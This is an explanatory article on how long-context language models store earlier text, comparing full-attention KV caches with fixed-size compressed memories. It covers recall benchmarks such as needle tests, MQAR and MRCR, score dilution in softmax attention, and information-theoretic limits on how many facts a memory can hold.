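# Compressed memory and exact recall in long-context language models

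## What does a language model keep of what it has read?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. To predict well, it needs some record of the text so far, which engineers call the context. The two broad ways to keep this record are to store a separate entry for every piece of text, so that the record grows with the text, and to compress older text into a smaller memory, which saves space and computing time but loses detail. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, describe models with compressed memories that predict nearly as well overall as ordinary models but are worse at retrieving something mentioned earlier. Exact recall is the ability to reproduce a specific item from the context, such as a number, a name or an instruction, without error.

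### Tokens, prediction and loss

Models read text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, a token covers 3.94 characters of English on average, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A million tokens is therefore about four million characters, or about seven novels of ordinary length.

At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities given to the tokens that did come next. *Relational Memory Augmented Language Models* (2022) and most of the field define a language model this way. Training raises the probabilities of the correct tokens. The usual measure of success is the loss, which is the average surprise at the next token, and lower is better. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm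 of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. The loss on a token is 0.69 nats if the model gave it a probability of one half, and zero if the model gave it a probability of one.

Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a model with about 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Its loss on ordinary tokens of unseen web text was 2.39 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 9% for the correct token. Many papers report this loss as perplexity, which is its exponential. Here the perplexity is about 11, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eleven equally likely tokens. Researchers usually average loss and perplexity over all the tokens of a text, so a severe failure on a small class of tokens hardly changes either number.

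### Attention as a lookup

Most language models are transformers, the architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. Their central operation, attention, works like a lookup in a table. For each token, the model computes three vectors, that is, lists of numbers. The key serves as an address, the value holds the content to be passed on, and the query expresses what is relevant at the current position. To process token t, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token up to that point (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). It divides each score by the square root of the vectors' length d, so that scores do not grow with the size of the vectors. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

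oₜ = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ/√d)

For all positions at once, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

The exponential matters a great deal for recall because it magnifies differences between scores. If one key scores five points above another, its weight is about 148 times as large. A query that matches one key well can therefore pick out a single entry among thousands and return its value almost unmixed. A transformer runs this lookup in several parallel heads, each with its own queries, and repeats it in dozens of layers.

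### Why the cache grows

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when new text arrives, because no token attends to later ones. The model computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. Full attention is attention that can read the cached entry of every earlier token. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) describes the cache as a variable-length memory bank and says such a memory is generally infeasible for extremely long sequences.

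The arithmetic bears that out. Take a model with 32 layers and 8 key-value heads, the figures for the smallest Llama 3 model, with vectors of 128 numbers per head at 16 bits (2 bytes) each. For every token it must store one key and one value in each head of each layer:

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

The cache for a million tokens takes about 131 gigabytes. The text itself would fit in 4 megabytes, so the cache uses some 33,000 bytes per character. The model already saves memory by having its 32 query heads share keys and values in groups of four; without this sharing, each token would take four times as much. The largest Llama 3 model, with 126 layers and the same 8 key-value heads, would need about 516 gigabytes for the same text.

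At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of the small model (8 billion parameters) take up 16 gigabytes, and its cache becomes larger than that at roughly 122,000 tokens. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026), a survey of memory compression, puts this point at around a hundred thousand tokens for transformers in general. Those figures are for a single text, but a server that handles many users at once holds a cache for each. *Leave No Context Behind* (Munkhdalai, Faruqui and Gopal, 2024) cites a figure of 3 terabytes for a model of 500 billion parameters working on 512 texts of only 2,048 tokens each. A larger cache also slows the model, which rereads the whole cache for each new token it writes.

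One remedy is sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens, so the cache stops growing. Information from outside the window can still reach a token through successive layers. *Introduction to Transformers* shows that with a window of n tokens, two layers reach back 2n − 1. But this information has passed through the vectors of the tokens in between, and the model can no longer read the original cache entry. Another remedy, popularized by DeepSeek, is to cache a smaller vector for each token, so the cache still grows, but more slowly.

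### From a growing cache to a fixed-size state

Linear attention removes the growth altogether. In the formula above, the exponential binds each key to the query, so the model has to hold on to every key until it knows the query. Suppose we drop the softmax and its scaling. The output becomes

oₜ = Σᵢ (qₜ·kᵢ)vᵢ

The query is now a common factor, and ordinary algebra allows us to take it out of the sum. What remains inside, Σᵢ kᵢvᵢᵀ, does not involve the query at all, so the model can add it up as it reads. Call this running total S:

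Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ, with output oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

The term kₜvₜᵀ is a square grid of numbers, each the product of one entry of the key and one entry of the value. The model adds this grid to S, then discards the key and the value. S is a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that the layer updates at every token. Its number of entries is called the state size.

When keys and values have 128 numbers each, S has 16,384 entries per head, the same number as in the keys and values of 64 tokens. If all 8 key-value heads in all 32 layers of the model above used such a state, the total would be 8.4 megabytes at 16 bits, regardless of the text's length. The cache for a million tokens is more than 15,000 times as large.

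Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) worked out this form of attention in *Transformers are RNNs*. They replaced the exponential with a simpler similarity function that splits into a key part and a query part. They showed that the result is a recurrent neural network, an older kind of model that carries a fixed-size summary from one step to the next. This reduced the total work for a text of N tokens from order N² to order N, and made generation of very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, traced the idea to networks of the early 1990s in which one network learns to write the weights of another. On that view, S is a small set of weights that the model writes as it reads the text.

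Plain addition never removes anything, and two changes to the update rule give the model a way to erase. The forget gate multiplies the old state by a number αₜ between 0 and 1, which the layer computes from the current token:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

It erases the same fraction of everything in the state, whatever the key. With a constant α of 0.99, an association keeps 37% of its strength after 100 tokens and less than 1% after 500. The delta rule, which Schlag and colleagues brought to linear transformers, first reads out what the state currently returns for the new key and then writes only the difference:

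Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

It erases the value now stored under that key without changing values stored under keys at right angles to it. The number βₜ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how completely the old value is replaced.

Current layers of this type mostly differ in how they combine the two operations. Mamba-2 has a forget gate with one α per head, DeltaNet has the delta rule, and Gated DeltaNet has both. Kimi Delta Attention gives each coordinate of the key its own rate of forgetting. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) goes further by separating how much the layer erases from how much it writes, which the delta rule controls with a single β.

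### How two keys corrupt each other

A small example shows what goes wrong in such a state. Suppose a text gives the telephone extensions of two colleagues, 40 for Anna and then 10 for Anne. If each key has two entries and each value is a single number, S is a list of two numbers. If the keys are at right angles, say (1, 0) for Anna and (0, 1) for Anne, the state after both sentences is (40, 10), and each key retrieves its own number exactly.

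Now suppose the model has given the two similar names similar keys: (1, 0) for Anna and (0.6, 0.8) for Anne. Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. The state is 40 × (1, 0) + 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (46, 8). Reading with Anna's key returns 46, which is her own 40 plus six tenths of Anne's 10. Reading with Anne's key returns 46 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.8 = 34, which is her own 10 plus six tenths of Anna's 40. Nothing in the state shows that these answers are wrong.

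| How the model stores the overlapping keys | What it holds after both sentences | Read-out for Anna (correct: 40) | Read-out for Anne (correct: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | (46, 8) | 46 | 34 |
| Forget gate, α = 0.5 | (26, 8) | 26 | 22 |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | (31.6, −11.2) | 31.6 | 10 |
| Softmax attention over a cache | two separate entries | 39.5 | 10.5 |

The forget gate weakens the older fact, which reduces its leakage into the newer one. The delta rule makes recall of the newer fact exact, but the correction it writes for Anne also changes the value recalled for Anna. The last row assumes that queries point along the right key and have length 10, and it omits the square-root scaling. Longer queries would bring softmax attention arbitrarily close to the true values, because the exponential widens the gap between a perfect match and a partial one. In linear attention, a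 longer query magnifies the right value and the leakage equally.

Some of this damage comes from the way the model writes to its state. The state (40, −17.5) would return both numbers exactly, and the delta rule would approach it if the two sentences were repeated many times, since each update is a step of gradient descent on the error for the current key, as Hatamizadeh and colleagues point out. If a third colleague is added, exact recall is impossible in general, because two numbers cannot satisfy three independent facts. Schlag and colleagues describe the limit in terms of orthogonal keys. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d of them, so only two in this example, and retrieval errors set in beyond that number. Real layers have far more room, enough for thousands of pairs after suitable training, but interference arises in the same way.

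### Four places where compression happens

A recurrent state is one of several forms of compressed memory. Colaco and Lahjouji observe that largely separate research communities have each dealt with the problem at a different point in the system and rarely cite each other. Most of the work falls into four forms.

Compression can be part of the architecture, as in the layers just described, where the model never has a full record of distant text. The memory may be a recurrent state or, in test-time training, a set of weights that the model updates while it reads. Developers normally train the model with this memory from the start, so it can learn what to store in it.

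The KV cache of an ordinary transformer can also be shrunk after it has been computed. Some methods use eviction, which permanently deletes some entries, usually those that have received little attention so far. Others store every entry at lower precision, for instance 2 bits per number instead of 16, or merge similar entries. Eviction could delete a lone telephone number in the middle of a document, whereas lower precision makes all entries slightly less accurate, including those for the telephone number.

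Soft tokens are a few learned vectors that stand in for a longer stretch of text. A compressor, often a copy of the model, reads a passage and produces vectors that replace ordinary tokens in the input. The compressor can reduce a whole document to a single vector, but people can't read the vectors to check what is missing.

The last form is a written summary. Agents are models that carry out long tasks by calling tools and reading the results. Their histories outgrow any context window, so many agents replace the earlier part with a shorter version, a process usually called compaction. A summary is readable and works with any model, but it omits whatever seemed unimportant when it was written.

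Colaco and Lahjouji regard two properties, which apply across these forms, as decisive for which methods fail. The first is whether the system chooses what to keep before it knows the question, which makes the compression query-agnostic. The second is whether it can retrieve the original text afterwards, which makes the memory reversible. Almost by definition, a query-agnostic method without reversible memory will eventually drop something needed to answer a question. How often this happens in practice has to be measured, and it depends heavily on the questions.

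### Early designs and what followed

The first attempts to carry memory past the training window stored it uncompressed. Developers used to cut long articles into segments, and a transformer processing one segment had no access to the one before. Transformer-XL, from 2019, stored the internal vectors of the preceding segment and let the current one attend to them, a method the survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) calls segment-based recurrence. Training did not adjust the stored vectors, which saved computation. Each layer used the previous segment's output from the layer below, so models with more layers could draw on text from further back. The model discarded stored vectors once they passed a set age.

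*Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) changed that last step. When a memory grew too old for the detailed store, a learned function compressed it together with its neighbours, three into one in the paper's illustration, and moved the result to a second, coarser store. The second store was also finite, so the model eventually discarded these compressed memories too.

Infini-attention, which Munkhdalai and colleagues at Google proposed in 2024, combined the two lines of work. The model reads in segments of about 2,000 tokens, with ordinary attention inside each. It then adds the segment's keys and values to a matrix like S above, either by plain addition or by a form of the delta rule. A learned gate in each head mixes the matrix's output with that of local attention. In tests of small models on a collection of books, this memory held 1.6 million numbers, while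 another model that cached old keys and values stored 183 million, 114 times as many. Infini-attention also had better perplexity, at 9.65 against 11.37. A version with 8 billion parameters set a record at the time for summarising whole books of up to 500,000 tokens.

Munkhdalai and colleagues tested exact recall by hiding a random number, a passkey, in long filler text and asking the model for it. Before any training on the task, their model with plain addition scored 98% at a length of 32,000 tokens when the passkey was near the end, where local attention could probably still read it. It scored 14% when the passkey was at the start and 13% when it was in the middle. After 400 training steps on inputs of 5,000 tokens, it scored 96%, 94% and 100% at a million tokens for the start, middle and end, and the delta-rule version scored 100% at all three positions. This shows that a fixed-size matrix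 can carry a number across a million tokens. But the test is easy, because the filler repeats the same few sentences and the delta rule leaves the matrix unchanged when an association is already stored, so almost nothing interfered with the passkey.

Engineers at Hugging Face had trouble repeating the success. *A failed experiment* (2024) describes how they added Infini-attention first to a 200-million-parameter model and then to Llama 3 8B. In one run, the small model always found the passkey when it was in the current segment but never when it was in the previous one. Results got worse the more often the model compressed its memory. The engineers spent most of their time on training faults, mainly gates that stayed stuck near the middle of their range. Once the gates could move, the model began to recall some details from earlier segments. Their experience is stronger evidence that the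 method is unreliable than that such a matrix can hold too little.

A later study, *Probing the Limits of Compressive Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), separates prediction from recall more cleanly. It compares two models of 300 million parameters, one trained with Infini-attention and one with the memory switched off. Their final losses were nearly equal, at 3.72 and 3.68 nats. After training on passkeys, the model with the memory was clearly better at 4,096 tokens, finding 96% of the passkeys placed a quarter of the way in, against 59% for the other. At 16,384 tokens it found 45% of the passkeys at the very start, against 14%, and both models found none at the other positions. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to repeated compression. That can be only part of the cause, since the model without a compressed memory failed at the same positions. The training text is a more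 likely cause, because half of the documents were shorter than 418 tokens, well under the 1,024-token segment, so the memory was little used.

Rodkin, Kuratov and colleagues (2024) continued work on segment memories in *Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer*, combining a delta-rule store with special memory tokens that pass from segment to segment. Their model, with only 137 million parameters and training on 16,000 tokens, answered questions about a single fact in 50 million tokens of text with 79.9% accuracy. They had trained it on that type of question, so it could learn which kind of sentence to save. In *Towards Compressive and Scalable Recurrent Memory*, Song, Kai and colleagues (2026) store the history as the coefficients of a curve fitted to it. They report lower perplexity than a cache-based memory 16 times the size, but they had to rebuild all the earlier designs for the comparison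 because, they say, prior work was difficult to reproduce.

More research went into the recurrent layers themselves. Colaco and Lahjouji see this as the dominant line of work since 2023, running from Mamba and RWKV to DeltaNet and its later gated versions. They attribute Infini-attention's problems to its lack of a good policy for what to overwrite. Newer update rules provide better policies. Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared several of these rules in models with 1.3 billion parameters. Their own version, which separates erasing from writing, performed best overall, and its advantage was clearest in tests that hide facts in long filler text.

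## How is exact recall tested, and does keeping everything guarantee it?

A needle test hides one or more short facts (the needles) in long filler text (the haystack) and asks the model to retrieve them. The tester knows the correct answer and can place it anywhere, so scoring is automatic at any text length and needle position. Difficulty varies greatly between versions of the test, depending on how long the answer is, how many other entries resemble the right one, and how many items the model has to return.

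### From a passkey to a repeated poem

| Test | Sample item | Information in the answer | Similar entries in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | "The passkey is 71432." What is the passkey? | 17 bits | none |
| Number needle | "The magic number for lantern is 5820164." What is the number for lantern? | 23 bits | none |
| UUID needle | The same sentence with the code 3f9c1b7e-52d0-4a68-9e14-b07c6d21f385 | 122 bits | none |
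| Key-value list | Hundreds of pairs of such codes. Which code belongs to 3f9c1b7e-…? | 122 bits | every other pair |
| Multi-key needle | Different numbers for "lantern", "lanterns" and "old lantern". What is the number for "old lantern"? | 23 bits | from a few to thousands |
| Multi-value needle | Four numbers for "lantern", far apart. What are they all? | 93 bits | none besides the four |
| Multi-query needle | One number each for "lantern", "harbour", "violin" and "maple". What are all four? | 93 bits | the three others |
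| MQAR | Random pairs such as P 4, Q 9, R 1. What goes with R, P and Q? | 9 bits per value, if 512 values are possible | every other pair |
| MRCR | A long conversation with eight poems about lighthouses. What was the sixth? | a whole poem | the seven others |

A random decimal digit carries 3.3 bits of information, so a five-digit passkey carries about 17 bits, which a model can easily store but is very unlikely to guess. The passkey is often the only number in the text, so the model hardly needs a precise key to find it. *AnchorKV* (Khalaf, Shamshoum and colleagues, 2026), a study of cache compression, used a 64-digit passkey (213 bits) because every method it compared was close to perfect on shorter ones.

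A longer answer takes up more of a compressed memory and gives the model more chances to make an error. If a model copies each digit with 99% reliability, and errors are independent, it gets a five-digit number right 95% of the time and a 64-digit number 53% of the time. The digits already written help to locate the next one, though, so finding the place in the text is not 64 times as hard for a 64-digit number as for a single digit.

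Similar keys make the search harder. A key-value list has no filler, and every line is a plausible answer. A model that stores only an approximate version of each key can tell "lantern" from "violin", but it will confuse "lantern" with "lanterns". Retrieving several items is also harder than retrieving one. If a model finds each of four items 95% of the time, it finds all four only 81% of the time, again assuming independent errors.

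Multi-query associative recall (MQAR) uses no natural language. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which half of the vocabulary serves as keys and the other half as values. The sequence begins with key-value pairs in which no key occurs twice. A second part repeats every key once, among random padding tokens. At each repeated key, the model must output the value paired with it, and only these outputs are scored. For example, after the pairs P 4 Q 9 R 1, the second part might read R 8 5 P 2 Q 7. The correct outputs are 1 at R, 4 at P and 9 at Q. The numbers in the second part are padding.

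Because the pairs are random, grammar and general knowledge don't help. In one setting studied by Koren and colleagues, with 1,024 tokens in the vocabulary and 16 pairs, a model that answers every query correctly must have stored at least 144 bits of information about the values. The older version of the task, associative recall with a single query, tests only one of the pairs, so a model that has lost some of them can still pass by luck. Researchers mostly use MQAR to test small models trained for the purpose.

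The main test for large commercial models is MRCR, or multi-round coreference resolution. According to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, the model reads a long synthetic conversation containing repeated requests and must retrieve the response to one of them. If eight requests for a poem are worded alike, the poem's subject doesn't identify the answer, so the model must use the order of the requests to find the right poem and then reproduce it in full. OpenAI's version measures how closely the answer matches the original, so an average of 96% could mean a few completely wrong poems or small errors in many.

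### Why a single needle proves little

*RULER*, a 2024 benchmark, gathered many of these variants into a set of 13 tasks. The tasks fall into four groups (Mai and Attia, *HELM Long Context*, 2025), with eight on retrieval, one on multi-hop tracing, two on aggregation and two on question answering (*Jamba-1.5*, 2024).

The eight retrieval tasks are needle tests. Three have a single needle, three have many keys, one has several values and one has several queries. In the hardest one, the haystack is made up entirely of other needles, and both keys and values are UUIDs. The tracing task scatters assignments such as X = 12345, Y = X and Z = Y through the text, and the model must name every variable that holds 12345. For aggregation, the model must report the most common words in a long list, so no single place contains the answer. The question-answering tasks place the relevant paragraphs among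 unrelated ones.

*RULER* (2024) reports results for 17 models at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The models scored perfectly on the ordinary single-needle test, but almost all did worse on the other tasks as the input grew. Common errors included mistaking distractors for the answer, copying irrelevant text from the context, and answering from general knowledge instead of from the input. Chroma's *Context Rot*, a later report on 18 models including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, also describes near-perfect scores on the standard needle test and reliability that fell with length, even on simple tasks.

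One reason for the gap is that a needle, such as a sentence about a magic number in an essay, stands out. A memory that saves surprising text will keep it while dropping most ordinary details. A 100,000-token contract contains thousands of details a reader might ask about, and few of them stand out. The single-needle test also requires the memory to hold only one short fact, which even a very small memory can do.

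Averages over many tasks can also hide failures of recall. In RULER, a model's "effective length" is the longest input at which its average score is at least 85.6%, the score of an older model at 4,000 tokens. A model that scored perfectly on twelve tasks and zero on the thirteenth would average 92% and still meet the threshold. Judging exact recall therefore requires separate scores for the multi-key tasks.

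A model can fail a recall test for reasons other than memory. The Jamba-1.5 team could not reproduce the published RULER results for Google's Gemini Pro because the model often refused or failed to answer. They suspected this was due to an update since the original test.

### One match against 100,000 distractors

A model with full attention stores all the information it needs for these tests, but it can still fail to pick out the right entry. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to a property of softmax they call score dilution. The attention weights must add up to one, so every additional token takes some weight away from the others.

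Suppose the right token scores Δ points higher than each of m distractors. Its weight is then

w = 1 / (1 + m·e^(−Δ))

With a lead of five points over a single rival, the right token gets about 99% of the total. Against 1,000 rivals, m·e^(−5) is 6.7, so the right token gets 1/7.7, or 13%. Against 100,000 rivals, it gets 0.15%.

| Lead over each distractor | Weight with 1,000 distractors | Weight with 100,000 distractors |
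|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 13% | 0.15% |
| 10 points | 96% | 18% |
| 15 points | over 99.9% | 97% |

For the right token to get 90% of the weight, its lead must be ln(9m), which grows with the logarithm of the number of distractors, m. The required lead is 9.1 points for 1,000 distractors, 13.7 for 100,000 and 16.0 for a million. If the lead stays fixed while a constant share of the tokens score within a fixed margin of the right one, the right token's weight shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer.

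This limit is much milder than the one on a fixed-size memory, because a logarithm grows slowly and a model can widen all its leads by producing longer query vectors. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 distractors takes queries about one and a half times as long. The similarity of the keys matters more. In the simplified setting of the Anna and Anne example, where keys have length 1 and the query points along the right one, a distractor whose key has a dot product of 0.6 with the right key trails by 0.4 times the length of the query. A query of length 34 is then enough to overcome 100,000 such distractors, but if the dot product is 0.95, the length has to be 274. The keys of ordinary filler text are mostly far from the needle's key, which helps to explain why a single needle is easy to find in an essay and hard to find in a haystack of UUIDs.

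A low weight on the right token doesn't always mean a wrong answer, because unrelated values partly cancel in the average. If the values of the 1,000 distractors above have equal length and point in random directions, their combined contribution is about a fifth as long as the right token's, even though they hold 87% of the weight. With 100,000 distractors and the same five-point lead, their contribution is about twice as long as the right token's. The formula also describes a single head, and later layers and other heads may recover what that head misses.

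### Dilution in trained models

Bansal and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, they planted a one-line bug in a code repository and asked the model to locate it from a short description. In the other, the model had to find the one faulty entry in a log of bank transfers. They kept the error the same and added more code or transfers around it. They also measured how much attention went to the faulty line, averaged over all layers and heads.

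The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy and attention both collapsed well before 10,000 tokens, even though it wrote out its reasoning before answering. The last two columns of the table show the results of training the model's queries on the text in question instead.

| Task and input length | Accuracy with written reasoning | Attention on the faulty line | Accuracy after query training | Attention after query training |
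|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank log, 512 tokens | 36% | 0.46 | 28% | 0.42 |
| Bank log, 9,560 tokens | 1% | 0.04 | 8.4% | 0.25 |
| Code, 512 tokens | 50% | 0.64 | 45.7% | 0.58 |
| Code, 10,000 tokens | 10% | 0.12 | 20.2% | 0.35 |

The decline in the first two columns is weaker evidence for dilution than it looks. The question about the bank log gives the model no key to look up, so it has to check the arithmetic of each transfer, and a longer log means more checking. The model may pay little attention to the faulty line because it has not recognised the fault. The code task is closer to a lookup, because the description gives the model something to match, and accuracy fell less on that task.

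The query training is more informative because its results imply that the cache held information the original queries failed to retrieve. After the model had read the text, Bansal and colleagues froze the KV cache and adjusted only the weights that turn tokens into queries. They used 32 training steps, each on a 128-token passage from the same text, which took about as much computation as writing 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Accuracy at 10,000 tokens of code doubled, even though the keys and values did not change. On short inputs the method did slightly worse than reasoning, and at the longest lengths the model still missed most of the errors.

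The supporting theory fits the method only loosely. Bansal and colleagues show that a training step on the right token's attention weight moves the query towards that token's key and away from the average key. But nobody knows in advance which token is right, so they trained on ordinary next-token prediction and relied on this having a similar effect. The method seems to carry over to real documents to some extent. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points on average on two collections of long-text tasks. The gains were largest on tasks where the model had to find something and smaller on summaries.

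The paper also proves that when a model reasons in writing, each token it writes can carry information from the needle only in proportion to the attention that token gives to the needle. Writing more text therefore doesn't help until one of the new tokens finds the needle. But a model can write down the name it is looking for, which changes its next queries, so the proof does not rule out that reasoning helps recall.

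### How the strongest models score now

According to LLM Stats, GPT-5 scored 95.2% in 2025 on the easiest version of OpenAI's MRCR test, with two similar requests in conversations of up to 128,000 tokens. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) describes the eight-needle version, which has eight such requests, as the core standard at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by March 2026. Later that year, the best models nearly solved it. The table combines figures from two model announcements, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*.

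| Model | MRCR, 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | MRCR, 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 66.3% | 55.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 98.5% | 98.1% |

Meta does not state how many needles its test uses, but it lists the same two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI does for eight needles, so the tests are probably the same. *Long Context Benchmarks* warns against comparing MRCR scores from different sources, partly because reasoning settings differ. OpenAI reports the best score across all levels of reasoning effort. Therefore, the gap of under two points between the two leading models at the longest lengths means little.

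The jumps between versions are too large for such explanations alone. Muse Spark gained more than 40 points at the longest lengths from one version to the next, although Meta also gave the newer model a higher reasoning setting. These scores would not be possible if dilution always kept recall low at a million tokens. But neither company describes the attention layers behind its scores, so we can't tell whether full attention, better training or longer reasoning made the difference. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

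*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) reported that models used information at the beginning and end of a long input better than information in between, and Bansal and colleagues still described strong position sensitivity in 2025. The 100% average on MRCR shows no such weakness up to 512,000 tokens, since the requested item can be anywhere in the conversation. Score dilution does not predict a weak middle either, because its formula includes the number of distractors but not their positions. The effect describes how earlier models behaved and may persist in smaller ones, but it is not a general law of long inputs.

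A model can score high on recall and still be unable to use everything it has read. The GraphWalks benchmark fills the context with a list of links between nodes. According to Agentpedia, which reports figures from Anthropic's own documentation, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 at a million tokens when it had to find the nodes that link directly to a given one. It scored 79.4 when it had to follow links outward step by step. Both tasks used equally long text, so the extra errors probably come from chaining lookups.

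The contrast is greater on realistic documents. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* measures how well models combine evidence from long, fragmented medical records. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passes 43.9% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra, which has near-perfect MRCR scores, passes 41.7%. The task requires judgement about what matters as well as recall, so a low pass rate does not prove that a model has poor memory.

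### Lost, or only not found

A model can fail to recall information either because it is missing from memory or because the query does not retrieve it. With full attention, only the second can happen, as long as the text fits in the context window. With eviction, the first is common. Khalaf and colleagues point out that a token that received little attention from earlier queries is gone by the time it becomes relevant to a later one, and that neither reasoning nor better search can recover it.

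A recurrent state can fail in both ways, even in the two-number example. After plain addition, the state for Anna (40) and Anne (10) was (46, 8), and querying it with Anna's own key returned 46 instead of 40. The state still contained both numbers, but Anna's key was the wrong query for recovering hers. The query (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to Anne's key, returns 46 − 6 = 40.

One correct answer, to any wording of the question, is good evidence that a fact was in memory, provided the model could not have guessed it. Repeated wrong answers are much weaker evidence that the fact was missing. Researchers can learn more by keeping the memory fixed and changing only how the model reads it, as Bansal and colleagues did with the KV cache. For small Mamba models, Koren and colleagues multiplied the recurrent state by the model's own weights and recovered a readable table of the stored pairs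 without using the model's answers.

Neither technique can recover more than the memory can hold, so no choice of query would help if a third colleague were added to Anna and Anne.

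## How many facts can a fixed-size memory hold?

The two-number state in the Anna and Anne example has no room for a third colleague's extension because the model can read the state only by multiplying and adding. A cleverer scheme could pack several extensions into the digits of the same two numbers, but no fixed-size memory of any kind can store more information than it has bits.

### A limit from counting bits

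Suppose a text contains N independent facts, each equally likely to take any of 2ᵇ values, so each carries b bits. A model reads the text, keeps a memory of B bits, and only then receives a question about one of the facts.

The memory can hold at most B bits of information about all the facts together. Because the facts are independent, the information it holds about each one adds up to no more than this total, or at most B/N bits per fact on average. The average uncertainty remaining about a fact is therefore at least b − B/N bits.

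Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, turns this uncertainty into errors. If the model's best guess is wrong with probability P, the remaining uncertainty is at most 1 + Pb bits: one bit to settle whether the guess is right, and up to b more to find the correct value when it is wrong. Together, the two statements give

b − B/N ≤ 1 + Pb, and therefore P ≥ 1 − (B/N + 1)/b

Storing 1,000 random seven-digit codes takes about 23,250 bits, because each code carries log₂ 10⁷ ≈ 23.25 bits. A 10,000-bit memory has only 10 bits per code, so at least 1 − 11/23.25 ≈ 53% of lookups fail.

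A simple memory comes close to this limit by storing the first 430 codes in full and discarding the rest. It fails on 57% of lookups. Another memory of the same size could keep the first three digits of all 1,000 codes, but a guess at the other four digits of a code would be right only once in 10,000 times.

The average surprise at a code is the same for both memories, about 13.3 bits. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which derives the same bound on errors, also proves that no memory can bring the average surprise below b − B/N, here 13.25 bits. Both memories nearly reach that minimum, yet one recalls 43% of the codes and the other almost none. The number of bits limits exact recall, but recall also depends on how the memory uses them.

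The bound applies only to facts that can't be predicted from the rest of the text. If the 1,000 codes were consecutive numbers, the memory would need to store only the first code and the rule that each code is one more than the last. Much of an ordinary contract is also predictable, but most of its account numbers, amounts and identifiers are not.

### The price of not knowing the question

Colaco and Lahjouji also derive a limit from Fano's inequality, and they apply it to every form of compressed memory. In their version, the probability of error is at least

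(H(Y|Q) − B − 1) / log₂|Y|

where H(Y|Q) is the uncertainty about the answer given the question, and |Y| is the number of possible answers. This is correct, but it compares the whole memory with a single answer. For the seven-digit codes, H(Y|Q) is 23.25 bits and B is 10,000, so the result is far below zero and rules nothing out. The formula implies errors only when the entire memory is smaller than about 22 bits.

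That comparison would be right if the system knew the question before writing its memory, because it could then store one code and drop the other 999. For query-agnostic methods, Colaco and Lahjouji put the effective budget at roughly B − H(Q), where H(Q) is the uncertainty about which question will come. They describe H(Q) as exactly the budget lost by not knowing the query.

The counting bound shows that a memory needs at least 22,000 bits to answer any of 1,000 equally likely questions with 1% errors. Telling the system the question in advance takes H(Q) = log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and reduces the memory needed to 23 bits. Adding 10 bits of memory instead would give only 33 bits, far below the 22,000 needed when the question isn't known in advance.

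When the facts are independent, the extra memory needed because the question isn't known in advance grows in proportion to N, while H(Q) grows only with log N. When the facts overlap, the extra memory can be much smaller, and it is zero if all 1,000 questions are rewordings of a request for the same code. No formula based only on H(Q) can cover both cases. The correction strengthens the survey's warning about query-agnostic compression.

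### The lower bounds of 2024

Two papers from early 2024 proved such limits for recurrent language models. In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) proved that to solve MQAR, any recurrent model needs a state whose size in bits grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. Their proof uses communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to solve a problem together. Here the state is the only message passed from the part of the text with the pairs to the part with the queries.

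They also trained six types of layer on sequences of 256 tokens with up to 64 pairs and tested them on 1,024 tokens with up to 256 pairs. Within each type, a larger state almost always improved recall. But at equal state size, Mamba recalled more than sliding-window attention, while layers built on long convolutions, such as Hyena and H3, did clearly worse. A bound on bits cannot explain these differences, since it is the same for all layers with the same state size. The test sequences were also longer than the training sequences, so some errors may reflect poor generalisation rather than a full state.

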